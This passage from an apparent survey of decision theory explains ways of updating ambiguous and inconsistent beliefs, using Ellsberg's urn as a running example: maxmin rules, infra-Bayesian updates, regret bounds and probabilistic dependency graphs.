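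*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) restates Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. Most of them, including completeness and an Archimedean condition, also appear in Anscombe and Aumann's theory. The independence axiom is weaker because it applies only when the agent mixes both acts with the same constant act. A new axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires an agent that is indifferent between two acts to find a mixture of them at least as good as either. In the urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth 1/3.

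Restoring the full independence axiom recovers expected utility. Suppose the probability of an event A ranges from a to b over the set. A bet on A is worth a, and a bet against A is worth 1 − b. Full independence would make an even mixture of the two bets worth (a + 1 − b)/2. But the mixture has utility 1/2 in every state, so a must equal b. Since this holds for every event, the set contains only one prior.

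The rule is very cautious because it values a bet on black as if there were no black balls, even though there may be as many as 60.

### A plan that the news reverses

Hanany and Klibanoff consider an agent that hears whether the ball is yellow before it chooses between red and black. Yellow pays nothing in one problem and 1 in the other, whatever the agent chooses. Before hearing this, the agent plans to choose red in the first problem and black in the second, for the reasons in the table.

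The agent now hears "not yellow" and conditions each prior separately. As we saw with desirable gambles, the probability of red then ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, whatever yellow would have paid, so in the second problem the agent drops its plan and chooses red. It ends up with "red or yellow", which it valued at 1/3 before the news, instead of "black or yellow", which it valued at 2/3. It would have given up as much as 1/3 in every state to choose before hearing the news.

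The plan was good because black and yellow hedged each other, together covering 60 balls however many there were of each. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, yellow can no longer offset the uncertainty about black.

Maximum likelihood updating makes the agent abandon the other plan. The prior with no yellow balls gives "not yellow" probability 1, so the agent conditions only that prior. Black then has probability 2/3 and red 1/3, so the agent chooses black even when yellow would have paid nothing.

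A compromise called partial Bayesian updating conditions every prior that assigned the news at least some threshold probability k. For k between 1/3 and 1, the lowest probability of red is then still 1/3, and the lowest probability of black is 1 − 1/(3k). The agent prefers red when k is below 1/2, prefers black when k is above 1/2, and is indifferent when k is 1/2. No threshold makes it prefer red in the first problem and black in the second.

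Hanany and Klibanoff give the general reason. After the news, the two problems offer identical bets on the remaining states. An agent that ignores what yellow would have paid must rank those bets the same way in both problems, so it cannot keep both of its strict preferences.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, nevertheless justifies prior-by-prior conditioning by deriving it from a coherence condition between preferences before and after the news E, assuming that every prior gives E positive probability. In effect, an act should be worth a sure amount x after learning E exactly when "the act if E occurs, and x otherwise" was worth x before. In the urn, a bet on red is worth 1/3 after the news and, as the condition requires, the act that pays 1 on red, 0 on black and 1/3 on yellow is worth 1/3 before it.

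### Fixing the payoff where the event fails

In 1993 Gilboa and Schmeidler studied another way to define preferences after news, which starts by fixing an act h. After learning that event E has occurred, the agent prefers f to g if it had earlier preferred "f if E occurs, and h otherwise" to "g if E occurs, and h otherwise". The sure-thing principle makes the choice of h irrelevant for an agent that maximises expected utility, but the choice can change a maxmin agent's updated preferences.

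Pires describes their argument for letting h be the best prize. The agent then acts as if it would have received the best possible outcome had E failed, so the news is a disappointment, which suits an agent that is already pessimistic. In the urn, an act that pays x on red, y on black and 1 on yellow is worth

x/3 + min [ty + (2/3 − t)] = x/3 + 2y/3,

because yellow pays at least as much as black and the worst mix therefore contains no yellow balls. This is the expected utility of the act under the prior that maximum likelihood updating selects.

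The agreement with maximum likelihood updating holds for agents that also fit a related theory, Choquet expected utility. That theory replaces the set of priors with a single, possibly non-additive function on events. The urn agent fits it, with a function that assigns 0 to black, 0 to yellow and 2/3 to "black or yellow". According to Wang (2003), the same 1993 article shows that if an agent has Choquet preferences both before and after the news, then under the only admissible rules of this kind, the agent assumes that the event that did not occur would have yielded either the highest or the lowest possible payoff.

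No fixed h preserves every plan. Setting h to the best prize preserves the plan made when yellow pays 1, but not the one made when yellow pays nothing. In 1992, Mark Machina and Schmeidler instead defined conditional preferences by letting h be whatever the agent's plan yields outside E. But Hanany and Klibanoff prove that the resulting preferences can't always have the maxmin form. For some plans, no set of priors on E preserves the agent's earlier ranking of all the available acts that agree outside E, so an agent that wants to preserve that ranking needs a richer kind of belief.

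### Measures with an added constant

Vanessa Kosoy, who appeared earlier as a critic of Demski's approach to preferences over propositions, and Alexander Appel proposed such beliefs in 2020 as part of infra-Bayesianism. They replace each prior with a pair (m, b). The measure m gives every state a non-negative weight, but the weights need not sum to 1. The constant b is a non-negative amount of utility that the agent receives whatever happens. For acts with utilities between 0 and 1, a set of such pairs gives the value

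h(f) = min [Σ m(s) × f(s) + b], summing over states and minimising over the pairs.

The set is called an infradistribution if an act that always yields 0 has value 0, an act that always yields 1 has value 1, and some technical conditions hold. A set of priors is the special case in which every m is a probability function and every b is zero.

Different sets of pairs can define the same function from acts to values. Kosoy and Appel treat such sets as the same belief and use the largest to represent them all. They prove that infradistributions correspond one to one with functions h that are concave and suitably continuous, never decrease when a payoff rises, and assign 0 and 1 to the constant acts that pay 0 and 1. When h is linear, it is expected value under a single probability function, as in the classical theory.

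To update, we need the event E and a function g that gives the agent's payoff in each state outside E. Write f_E g for the act that pays f inside E and g outside it. Then

h(f | E, g) = [h(f_E g) − h(0_E g)] / [h(1_E g) − h(0_E g)].

The formula subtracts the value of receiving 0 throughout E, then divides by the difference in value between receiving 1 and receiving 0 there. Both numbers are the same for every f, so the agent ranks acts that pay g outside E the same way after the news as before. For each pair, the update keeps the weights inside E and adds the expected payoff outside E to the constant. It then shifts and rescales the whole set.

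Here is the calculation for "not yellow".

| | Yellow pays 1 | Yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier value of 0 on red and on black | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier value of 1 on red and on black | 1 | 1/3 |
| Earlier value of 1 on red only | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Earlier value of 1 on black only | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red after the update | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black after the update | 2/3 | 0 |

The agent keeps both plans. When yellow pays 1, the prior with no black balls becomes a weight of 1/3 on red plus a constant of 2/3. The constant makes up for the missing black balls, so this prior no longer counts against a bet on black.

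If the agent has a single prior P, then h(f_E g) is the sum of P(s) × f(s) inside E plus the sum of P(s) × g(s) outside it. The second sum appears in all four terms of the formula and cancels, which leaves

h(f | E, g) = Σ P(s) × f(s) / P(E), summing over the states in E.

This is ordinary conditioning, and g has disappeared.

The denominator takes the place of P(E), but with several priors it measures how much the agent has at stake in E. It is the lowest probability of E over the set if g is 0, and the highest if g is 1, so it can be zero for one payoff and positive for another. Suppose the urn agent learns that the ball is black. If the other colours would have paid 0, the denominator is 0 and the update is undefined, because in the worst case the agent's choice of what to do after black makes no difference. If they would have paid 1, the denominator is 2/3 and the update is defined.

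A payoff between 0 and 1 shows why sets of priors are not enough. If yellow pays w, the updated value of an act paying x on red and y on black is

[x + 2 × min(y, w)] / (1 + 2w).

When w is 1/2, this equals x/2 + min(y, 1/2). A bet that pays 1 on black is then worth 1/2, the same as a bet that pays 1/2 on black. Under any set of priors, halving the stakes would halve the value. The extra payoff adds no value here because once black pays more than yellow would have paid, the worst mix is the one with no black balls.

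### Beliefs that depend on values and plans

If yellow pays w, a bet on red is worth 1/(1 + 2w) after the news and a bet on black is worth 2w/(1 + 2w). Two agents with the same priors could hear the same news and still disagree about which colour is the better bet, only because they had different stakes in yellow. How much an agent now believes that the ball is black therefore depends on what it would have received if the ball had been yellow. In infra-Bayesianism, unlike in the classical theory, utilities affect how an agent learns as well as what it chooses.

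The stakes also affect what the agent learns about rival hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent with a prior over several infradistributions can update each one separately and then reweight them by Bayes' rule, with the denominators above in place of the likelihoods. For example, an agent might give probability 1/2 to facing Ellsberg's urn and 1/2 to an urn known to hold 30 balls of each colour. If yellow pays 1, the denominators for "not yellow" are 1 and 2/3, so the probability of Ellsberg's urn rises to 3/5. If yellow pays 0, they are 1/3 and 2/3, so it falls to 1/3.

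Critics can object that the payoff on yellow is irrelevant once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, so two agents with the same information and the same available bets should choose alike. The agent also has to remember its earlier plan, and an observer who doesn't know the plan can't predict the choice. Defenders can reply that the agent already took the possibility of this news into account when it made the plan. If it drops the plan, it does worse by the standard it used to make it.

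This dispute is hard to settle because the requirements conflict. Hanany and Klibanoff cite proofs that an agent must maximise expected utility and condition if it meets three requirements:

- it is dynamically consistent;
- it ignores what would have happened outside the event it has learned;
- it cares only about which outcome its choices yield in each state.

An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices must therefore relax at least one of them.

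It seems best to read the updated infradistribution as instructions for carrying out a plan, not as an opinion about the ball. As an opinion, it can be absurd. When yellow pays 0, a bet on red is worth 1 after the news, the same as a sure payment of 1, so the agent would be willing to exchange the sure payment for the bet even though the ball may be black. The agent was already indifferent between the corresponding acts before the news, because each wins on only 30 balls if there are no black ones. The fault therefore lies in the maxmin rule and the set of priors, and the update preserves it. If every prior gave black a probability of at least 1/6, the bet on red would be worth at most 2/3 of the sure payment.

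### Other ways to deal with the conflict

Epstein and Schneider allow only sets of priors for which the conflict never arises. They fix in advance what the agent will learn at each stage, and require the set to be rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior formed by taking the probabilities of the possible news from one member and the conditional probabilities after each piece of news from any others. They prove that an agent with maxmin preferences at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each prior by conditioning. When the set contains only one prior, this reduces to the classical result for expected utility and Bayesian conditioning.

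The urn agent's set of priors is not rectangular for news about yellow. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given "not yellow". In the original set, one falls as the other rises, because more black balls make "not yellow" more likely and red less likely given "not yellow". A rectangular set must contain every combination of the two probabilities. The smallest rectangular set containing the original priors therefore includes one that gives red a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red.

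With this larger set, "red or yellow" is still worth 1/3, but "black or yellow" is worth 0. The agent now plans to choose the bet that includes red in both problems and keeps to its plan, but it no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice. Epstein and Schneider obtain the same reversal from a narrower set of priors and accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this example. They distinguish the set that represents the agent's preferences from the set of probability laws it considers possible, so the figure of 1/9 need not reflect what the agent believes about the urn.

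Rectangular sets are more natural when the agent's uncertainty concerns one step at a time. In one example, a quantity goes up or down by 1 in each period, and the agent knows only that the probability of a rise lies between (1 − k)/2 and (1 + k)/2 for some number k. The agent knows of no link between the probability in one period and that in the next, so the set should include every combination of probabilities in this range. A set can be rectangular for one sequence of news but not for another. The original urn set, for instance, is rectangular if the agent first learns whether the ball is red.

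In Hanany and Klibanoff's approach, the agent keeps its original set of priors and chooses which ones to condition based on its plan and the available acts. In the first problem it plans to choose red, and the priors that support this choice after "not yellow" make red at least as likely as black, while in the second problem the supporting priors make black at least as likely as red. Their most cautious rule conditions every prior under which the planned act's expected utility, given the news, is at least as high as it is under some supporting prior.

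| Values after "not yellow" | Yellow pays 0: red, black | Yellow pays 1: red, black |
|---|---|---|
| Prior by prior | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff's most cautious rule | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/2 |
| Infra-Bayesian update | 1, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 |

The agent still has an ordinary set of priors after the news, but the set depends on the menu. Suppose we add a third option to both problems, which pays 0.6 on red or black and the same as the other options on yellow. The agent's plans do not change. To keep to red in the first problem, it must now drop every prior that gives red a probability below 0.6 after the news. To keep to black in the second, it must do the same for black, so the two sets have no priors in common.

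The infra-Bayesian update does not depend on the menu in this way, since it uses only the payoffs outside E. It also preserves the whole earlier ranking of acts that agree outside E, while Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the planned act remain optimal. They argue that dynamic consistency should require no more than this, because an agent can only abandon a plan it has made. When the set of priors is rectangular, their most cautious rule agrees with prior-by-prior conditioning. Their later article, *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, extends the approach beyond maxmin preferences.

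An agent can also accept the inconsistency and plan around it. The economist Robert Strotz suggested in the 1950s that a sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and treats them as a constraint. In the second problem, the urn agent would foresee that it will choose red if it hears "not yellow", so it would avoid the news or pay to commit itself to black. If it can do neither, it must accept an act it values at 1/3. Planning this way lets the agent keep Pires's condition and ignore payoffs in states it has ruled out. In a fourth group of models, including Wang's, the agent can care about how its uncertainty is resolved as well as about the outcome in each state.

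### Learning when no model is exactly right

Update rules also differ in how they treat an agent that begins in complete ignorance. Suppose the agent thinks a coin may have any fixed chance q of landing heads, from 0 to 1, and the first toss lands heads. If it conditions every prior that allows this, the chance of heads on the next toss may still be almost anything, and the agent will never learn. If it uses maximum likelihood updating, it keeps only q = 1 and becomes certain of heads after one toss. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, avoids both problems with a rule that keeps the conditional beliefs the agent is more confident in and drops the others. Both of the other rules are special cases of this one.

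The infra-Bayesian update can also avoid both extremes. If the payoff is 1 when the first toss lands tails, then after heads the value of a bet on heads next time is the minimum of q² + (1 − q) over q, which is 3/4. After ten heads in a row, with a payoff of 1 for any other sequence, it is about 0.96. These results depend on the payoffs. If the other sequences pay 0, the update is undefined, because in the worst case the coin never lands heads. An agent with a prior over several hypotheses can still update in this situation if at least one hypothesis has a positive denominator, since those with a denominator of zero receive no weight.

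Kosoy and Appel mainly want to describe agents that cannot represent their environment exactly. Proofs that a learning agent will do well usually assume that one of its models is true. Appel and Kosoy argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that this assumption is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, which is far more complex than the agent. They instead allow a model to be a constraint that describes only part of the environment. A household robot, for instance, might predict accurately how objects move but know only a range of probabilities for what people will do.

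In their framework, the agent chooses an action in each of T rounds, observes something and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns to each action a closed convex set of probability distributions over observations. It is true if the actual distribution always lies in the set, even if an adversary picks the distribution each time after studying the agent's past behaviour. Let v be the highest expected reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew M. Its regret is

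T × v − (its expected total reward), in the worst environment that M allows.

Suppose the agent bets on red or black in every round, and someone changes the mix of black and yellow balls between rounds. No model with fixed proportions of all three colours is true, but "a third of the balls are red" is, and it guarantees 1/3 per round. If at least half the balls are always black, and the agent's class also includes that model, the second model guarantees 1/2. An agent with low regret against every model in its class will then earn an average of nearly 1/2 or more in the long run. It benefits from the most favourable true constraint in its class without knowing everything else about the urn.

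Appel and Kosoy derive upper and lower bounds on regret from a quantity that measures how well an agent can balance earning reward against finding out which models are true. The bounds do not match exactly, but they determine which classes of models an agent can learn with regret that grows as a power of T below 1, where T is the number of episodes. For episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret per episode falls by a factor of 10, compared with about 4.6 for the old one.

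They also improve the bounds for bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options and observes only the result of its choice. For linear bandits with sets of distributions, which Kosoy studied in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), regret now grows linearly with the dimension of the model class instead of quadratically.

These results support worst-case choice with incomplete models, but they don't test the update rule. The models are ordinary sets of distributions with no added constants. In the episodic case, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start of each episode, so it cannot abandon a plan halfway through. The guarantee is modest by design, because it compares the agent's reward with the best worst-case reward rather than with that of the best policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy point to an earlier proof that regret against that policy can grow exponentially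 with the length of an episode.

Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in the episodic setting. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses efficiency for bandits. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over conventional learning agents in worst-case performance, which the maxmin rule is designed to optimise. An agent with this advantage can still earn less on average in environments that are not hostile.

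## Contradictory beliefs: probabilistic dependency graphs

Most of the frameworks so far are poorly suited to an agent that gives red, black and yellow probabilities of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2. The computer scientists Oliver Richardson and Joseph Halpern keep the contradictory numbers and measure how badly they conflict. Their framework began as a theory of belief, and Richardson later added utilities.

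### Scoring a distribution against the claims

*Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson and Halpern, 2021) defines a probabilistic dependency graph as having a node for each variable and an arrow for each claim. An arrow from X to Y carries a probability distribution over Y for every value of X. The arrow for an unconditional claim starts from a dummy variable with only one value. Each arrow also has a weight β, which records how reliable the modeller considers its probabilities. The claims need not agree. For example, two arrows from X to Y may carry different distributions.

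To compare a claim p with a candidate distribution μ, Richardson and Halpern use relative entropy:

D(μ ‖ p) = Σ μ(w) × log(μ(w)/p(w)), summing over the values w that μ considers possible.

This is zero when the two agree, and infinite if μ gives positive probability to something that p rules out. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The incompatibility of a joint distribution μ with the graph is

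Inc(μ) = Σ β × E[D(μ(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x))], summing over the arrows,

where E averages over the values x of X according to μ. The graph's degree of inconsistency is the lowest incompatibility that any joint distribution achieves. If all the weights are positive, it is zero exactly when some distribution satisfies every claim.

Suppose two equally trusted sources put the probability of red at 1/3 and 1/2, each with weight 1. If μ gives red probability m, its incompatibility is the sum of its relative entropies from (1/3, 2/3) and (1/2, 1/2). Let g be the geometric mean of the two distributions, divided by a constant Z so that it sums to 1. The sum is then

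2 × D(μ ‖ g) − 2 log Z, with Z = √(1/3 × 1/2) + √(2/3 × 1/2) ≈ 0.4082 + 0.5774 = 0.9856.

The first term is zero when μ equals g, so the best compromise is m = 0.4082/0.9856 ≈ 0.414. The degree of inconsistency is −2 log 0.9856 ≈ 0.029 nats.

If the first source has weight 2, the compromise moves to 0.386 and the inconsistency rises to 0.038. Richardson (2024), in *A Unified Theory of Probabilistic Modeling, Dependence, and Inconsistency*, explains a weight of 2 as hearing the claim independently from two people who each deserve weight 1. Two newspapers that copied the same story are not independent, so they should not count twice. The unit of weight is arbitrary, since multiplying every weight by ten does not change the compromise, though it makes the inconsistency ten times as large.

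In Richardson and Halpern's opening example, a visitor to a strange district thinks that guns are illegal there with probability 0.95 and "floomps" with probability 0.1. She then comes to believe that "floomp" is probably another word for gun, so she thinks the two have the same legal status with probability 0.92. No joint distribution fits all three claims. If each has weight 1, the best compromise makes guns illegal with probability 0.66 and floomps with probability 0.37, and the inconsistency is about 1.02 nats, 35 times that of the two sources. She can instead keep all three claims, look up the law, and delete whichever claim was wrong, whereas conditioning would already have overwritten her earlier opinions.

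The inconsistent urn agent can be scored in the same way, with one claim of weight 1 for each colour. Its degree of inconsistency is about 0.020 nats, and the nearest distribution assigns probability 0.281 to red, 0.281 to black and 0.438 to yellow.

### Filling gaps

A graph can also say too little. If its only claim is that red has probability 1/3, every prior in the urn agent's usual set has incompatibility zero. Richardson and Halpern's simplest interpretation of a graph is this set of distributions, which preserves the gap in the agent's beliefs. To select a single member, they add a second term, the information deficiency:

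IDef(μ) = Σ H(Y | X) − H(μ), summing over the arrows.

H(μ) is the entropy of μ, the average information needed to specify a complete outcome, and H(Y | X) is the information still needed to specify Y once X is known. The deficiency is high when following the arrows one at a time takes more information than describing the whole outcome directly, which means that μ contains correlations the arrows don't account for. (A second set of weights, α, can make some arrows count for more in this term. They are 1 unless stated otherwise.)

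The total score is Inc(μ) + γ × IDef(μ), where γ sets the importance of structure. If γ is positive and no greater than the smallest β, exactly one distribution has the lowest score. As γ shrinks to zero, these distributions converge to the one with the lowest IDef among those that minimise Inc. In the urn example, this limit gives each colour a probability of 1/3.

The tie-break follows from a preference for high entropy, and the agent still has no evidence about the ratio of black to yellow in the urn. An agent that wants to stay undecided should keep the set.

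### How conditioning returns

Suppose an agent has a prior P and becomes certain of an event E. For any distribution μ with μ(E) = 1,

D(μ ‖ P) = D(μ ‖ P(· | E)) − log P(E).

The last term doesn't depend on μ, and the other is zero only when μ is P conditioned on E. So among all distributions that are certain of E, the conditioned prior is closest to P in relative entropy. Its relative entropy from P is −log P(E), which is larger when E is less probable. If the three colours are equally likely, learning "not yellow" gives −log(2/3), or 0.405 nats.

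Suppose a graph contains two claims, the probability distribution P and the news that event E has occurred. Any distribution that gives E a probability below 1 has an infinite score, so the best distribution for the combined graph is P conditioned on E.

If the news only fixes the probability of E at some q below 1, and the agent trusts it completely, the closest distribution is

q × P(· | E) + (1 − q) × P(· | not E).

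This is Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. It changes the probability of E and preserves the relative probabilities of states within E and within its complement. If the urn agent's probability for "not yellow" becomes 0.9, red and black get 0.45 each and yellow gets 0.1. The relative entropy of this new distribution with respect to the old one is 0.150 nats.

Both results require the old beliefs to enter the graph as a single joint distribution. Richardson and Halpern also state, without proof, that adding news that is certain to any graph conditions its best distribution in the limit as γ goes to zero. The urn is a counterexample. Take the graph whose only claim is that red has probability 1/3. Its best distribution gives each colour 1/3, and conditioning that on "not yellow" raises red to 1/2. But if we add "not yellow" to the graph, then 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black satisfies both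 claims, so red stays at 1/3. The graph still holds the original claim after the news is added, whereas conditioning treats it as a prior belief that can be revised. An agent that wants to condition should therefore first replace its graph with the best joint distribution and then add what it has learned.

### Trusting a report

Uncertain evidence differs from evidence that the agent doesn't fully trust. *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) classes both Jeffrey's rule and conditioning as full-confidence updates, since the agent adopts the new probability completely and repeating the update changes nothing. An agent with less confidence in the evidence should move only part of the way towards the new probability.

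The weights in a graph can balance a report against the prior if the report gives E an intermediate probability. For example, if the prior gives "not yellow" a probability of 0.67, a report gives it 0.9, and both have weight 1, the result is about 0.81. But a flat assertion, which gives E probability 1, overrides the prior with any positive weight.

Richardson's more general theory does not depend on graphs. A learner starts with a belief state and receives an observation with some degree of confidence. Confidence ranges from none, which leaves the belief state unchanged, to full. One rule with confidence s mixes the old and conditioned distributions in proportions 1 − s and s. When the urn agent hears "not yellow" with confidence 1/2, this rule lowers the probability of yellow from 1/3 to 1/6. A rule from Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence lowers it to 1/5 at the same confidence. The two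 rules pass through the same distributions on the way to full conditioning but at different rates, so the meaning of a confidence of 1/2 depends on the rule.

Independent confidences s and s′ in the same observation combine to s + s′ − ss′. Under the mixing rule, hearing "not yellow" twice, with confidence 1/2 each time, has the same effect as hearing it once with confidence 3/4, and lowers the probability of yellow to 1/12.

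### Bayesian networks and computation

A Bayesian network represents a joint distribution by giving each variable a table of probabilities conditional on its "parents", with no cycles among the variables. To turn a network into a dependency graph, we treat each table as a claim and add a node for the joint value of a variable's parents. Richardson and Halpern prove that the network's distribution is then the only one with the lowest score, for any positive γ and any positive weights β.

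A probabilistic dependency graph is easier to extend than a Bayesian network. Suppose a network relates cancer to smoking and second-hand smoke, and someone reads a study reporting cancer in 10 per cent of people who use tanning beds and 1 per cent of those who don't. To add this finding to the network, the modeller would have to make tanning bed use another parent of cancer and specify how it interacts with smoking. With the graph, the modeller only has to add an arrow for the study, though it may contradict the other arrows.

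The result of learning in a Bayesian network depends on γ. Suppose two fair coins are independent and the agent learns that at least one landed heads. Conditioning gives each coin a 2/3 chance of heads. As γ goes to zero, however, the lowest-scoring distribution has exactly one head, equally likely to be on either coin, because this satisfies every claim while keeping each coin's chance of heads at 1/2. Setting γ and all the weights to 1 restores conditioning, since the total score is then the relative entropy from the network's distribution. But if two sources both put the probability of an event at 0.7, those settings give it about 0.85, whereas the limit as γ goes to zero gives 0.7. So no single γ gives the natural answer in both cases.

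Computing the degree of inconsistency is NP-hard in general. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson, Halpern and De Sa, 2023) gave the first tractable algorithm for variables with finitely many values. The search for the best distribution becomes a convex optimisation problem, which standard interior-point methods can solve. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for graphs of bounded treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. Inference in Bayesian networks has similar complexity, so allowing contradictions adds little computation.

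### Loss functions and local repair

Machine-learning systems learn by minimising a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits its data. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, showed that many standard losses measure a graph's inconsistency. Suppose a classifier gives probability p(y | x) to label y for input x, and a training example has that input and label. A graph containing the classifier and the example has inconsistency −log p(y | x), which is the usual training loss. The calculation is the same as the one for conditioning. Richardson concludes that people should choose a model of their situation and let the loss follow from it. This conclusion is weaker when the model is contrived, because we can reproduce almost any loss by adding an artificial claim that high-loss outcomes are improbable.

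*Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026) turns the measure into a procedure for changing beliefs. At each step the agent attends to some of the claims, calculates how inconsistent they are, and adjusts only those it controls. In the classifier example, adjusting the classifier is training, and adjusting the label is prediction. Adjusting the input produces an adversarial example, an input altered so that the classifier gives it a chosen label. The procedure also reproduces several established learning algorithms.

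In tests on small graphs with random contradictory claims, the procedure reduced the inconsistency every time. That alone is weak evidence of success, because an agent could remove every contradiction by discarding all its opinions, so Samiei and colleagues also measure how far the best joint distribution moves. Repairing one conflict can create another outside the agent's attention, and they do not establish when the procedure converges.

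### How far values enter

The 2021 paper covers beliefs alone. Richardson's thesis adds utilities, and Samiei and colleagues repeat the construction. The agent has a probability p(s) for each state, a claim about how states and actions produce outcomes, and a utility for each outcome. One further claim creates a conflict whenever utility is low. It concerns an auxiliary variable that the agent always observes to be true, and gives "true" a probability proportional to exp(u) when the utility is u. (For this to be a probability, utilities must have an upper bound.)

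Let βp be the weight of the beliefs about states and βb the weight of the auxiliary claim. If the agent fully trusts everything else in the graph, the inconsistency after choosing action a is, up to a constant,

−βp × log Σ p(s) × exp((βb/βp) × U(s, a)), summing over states,

where U(s, a) is the expected utility of a in state s. The agent chooses the action with the lowest inconsistency. As βp grows without limit, this becomes the action with the highest expected utility. If instead βb grows without limit, the agent chooses by the best state that it considers possible.

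Between these limits the agent is too optimistic. Suppose it gives each colour probability 1/3 and must choose between a bet that pays 1 on red and a sure 0.4. With equal weights, the agent values the bet at log(e/3 + 2/3), or about 0.45, so it takes the bet, even though the bet's expected utility is only 1/3. The agent values bets at their expected utility only when its beliefs have infinite weight compared with the auxiliary claim.

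The model must also restrict what the agent may adjust, because the agent could otherwise reduce the conflict by changing its preferences or by persuading itself that the ball is red. Richardson rejects wishful thinking because it tends to produce more inconsistency later. But the score at the time of choice does not penalise it, so the modeller has to put the beliefs outside the agent's control.

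This construction therefore recovers expected utility as a rule for choosing, but it takes a single utility for each outcome as given, whereas Savage's theorem derives utilities from preferences. No such utilities can represent an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the framework represents contradictory beliefs much better than contradictory preferences.

### Measuring incoherence by betting losses

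Philosophers and statisticians had earlier measured incoherence by how much a bookmaker can take from the agent. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed dividing the guaranteed loss by a measure of the size of the bets, since otherwise doubling the stakes would make the same beliefs seem twice as incoherent. There are several ways to measure size, such as limiting each stake to 1 or limiting the total of the stakes to 1.

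| Beliefs | Largest sure loss, each stake at most 1 | Largest sure loss, stakes totalling 1 | Inconsistency with all weights 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1/3, black 1/3, yellow 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/18 | 0.020 |
| Red 1/3 and red 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0.029 |
| Red 1/4 and red 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.288 |
| Red 0 and red 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.511 |

The urn agent and the agent with two sources are equally incoherent by the first betting measure but not by the second. The measures disagree more sharply on the last two rows, where 1/4 against 3/4 is the worse conflict by both betting measures, but 0 against 2/5 is worse by relative entropy. This is because a source that gives red probability zero rules out any compromise.

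The betting measures are also distances. If each stake is limited to 1, the largest sure loss equals the smallest total change in the agent's probabilities that would make them coherent. If the sum of the stakes is limited to 1 instead, this loss equals the smallest possible value for the largest single change. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have used such distances to argue that agents who can't be perfectly coherent still gain accuracy and reduce their sure losses by getting closer to coherence, provided that they measure closeness in a suitable way.

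A betting loss has a practical meaning that 0.029 nats lacks, at least for an agent that will bet at all its stated prices. But the betting measures in the table give every opinion the same weight, so they can't distinguish a conflict between two experts from one between an expert and a rumour. The graph's weights can make that distinction, but the modeller has to supply them, and the right values can't be inferred from any pattern of choices in this theory.

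The choice of divergence also matters. Richardson defends relative entropy as the expected extra code length from encoding events with the wrong probabilities, but acknowledges that other measures would also be zero exactly when the claims agree. Some of these, such as Euclidean distance, don't reproduce conditioning. If an agent with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for red, black and yellow learns "not yellow", conditioning gives 0.71 for red and 0.29 for black, whereas the nearest distribution by Euclidean distance gives 0.65 and 0.35. Relative entropy and the chi-squared divergence, Σ (μ(w) − p(w))²/p(w), both reproduce conditioning, since each makes the conditioned prior the closest distribution that is certain of E. For the sources that put red at 1/3 and 1/2, the chi-squared divergence gives a compromise of 0.412 and an inconsistency of 0.059.

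Whether a set of claims is contradictory therefore doesn't depend on which of these divergences we use or on the weights, as long as the weights are positive. Both affect how contradictory the claims are and which compromise is best.

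## Expected utility with other kinds of number: plausibility measures

An agent with infinitesimal probabilities still adds and multiplies in the usual way. Chu and Halpern (2004), in *Great Expectations. Part I*, replace the arithmetic as well as the numbers. They keep the form of the expected utility formula, a sum of products of belief and value, but let almost anything serve as the beliefs, the values, the sum and the product. Generalised expected utility, as they call it, can describe any preferences among acts, including cyclic and incomplete ones, so it is unclear how much it tells us about any particular agent.

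### The parts of the formula

A plausibility measure, which Halpern introduced with Nir Friedman in 1995, gives every event a plausibility. Plausibilities can belong to any partially ordered set with a lowest and a highest member, so two events may have plausibilities that nobody can compare. The measure must meet three conditions:

- the impossible event has the lowest plausibility;
- the event that contains every state has the highest;
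- an event is at least as plausible as any event it contains.

Utilities are even less restricted. They can come from any set with a relation "at least as good as", provided each member is at least as good as itself. The relation need not be complete or transitive, and the utilities could be words such as "terrific" and "terrible".

An expectation domain combines plausibilities with utilities. An operation ⊗ turns a plausibility and a utility into a value, an operation ⊕ combines two values into one, and a further relation compares values. The order and grouping in which we combine values must make no difference. Combining the highest plausibility with a utility must give back that utility, and the comparison of values must agree with the comparison of utilities. The generalised expected utility of an act f is then

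GEU(f) = ⊕ Pl(f yields x) ⊗ x, combining over the utilities x that f can yield.

If plausibilities are probabilities, utilities are real numbers, and ⊕ and ⊗ are ordinary addition and multiplication, this is expected utility.

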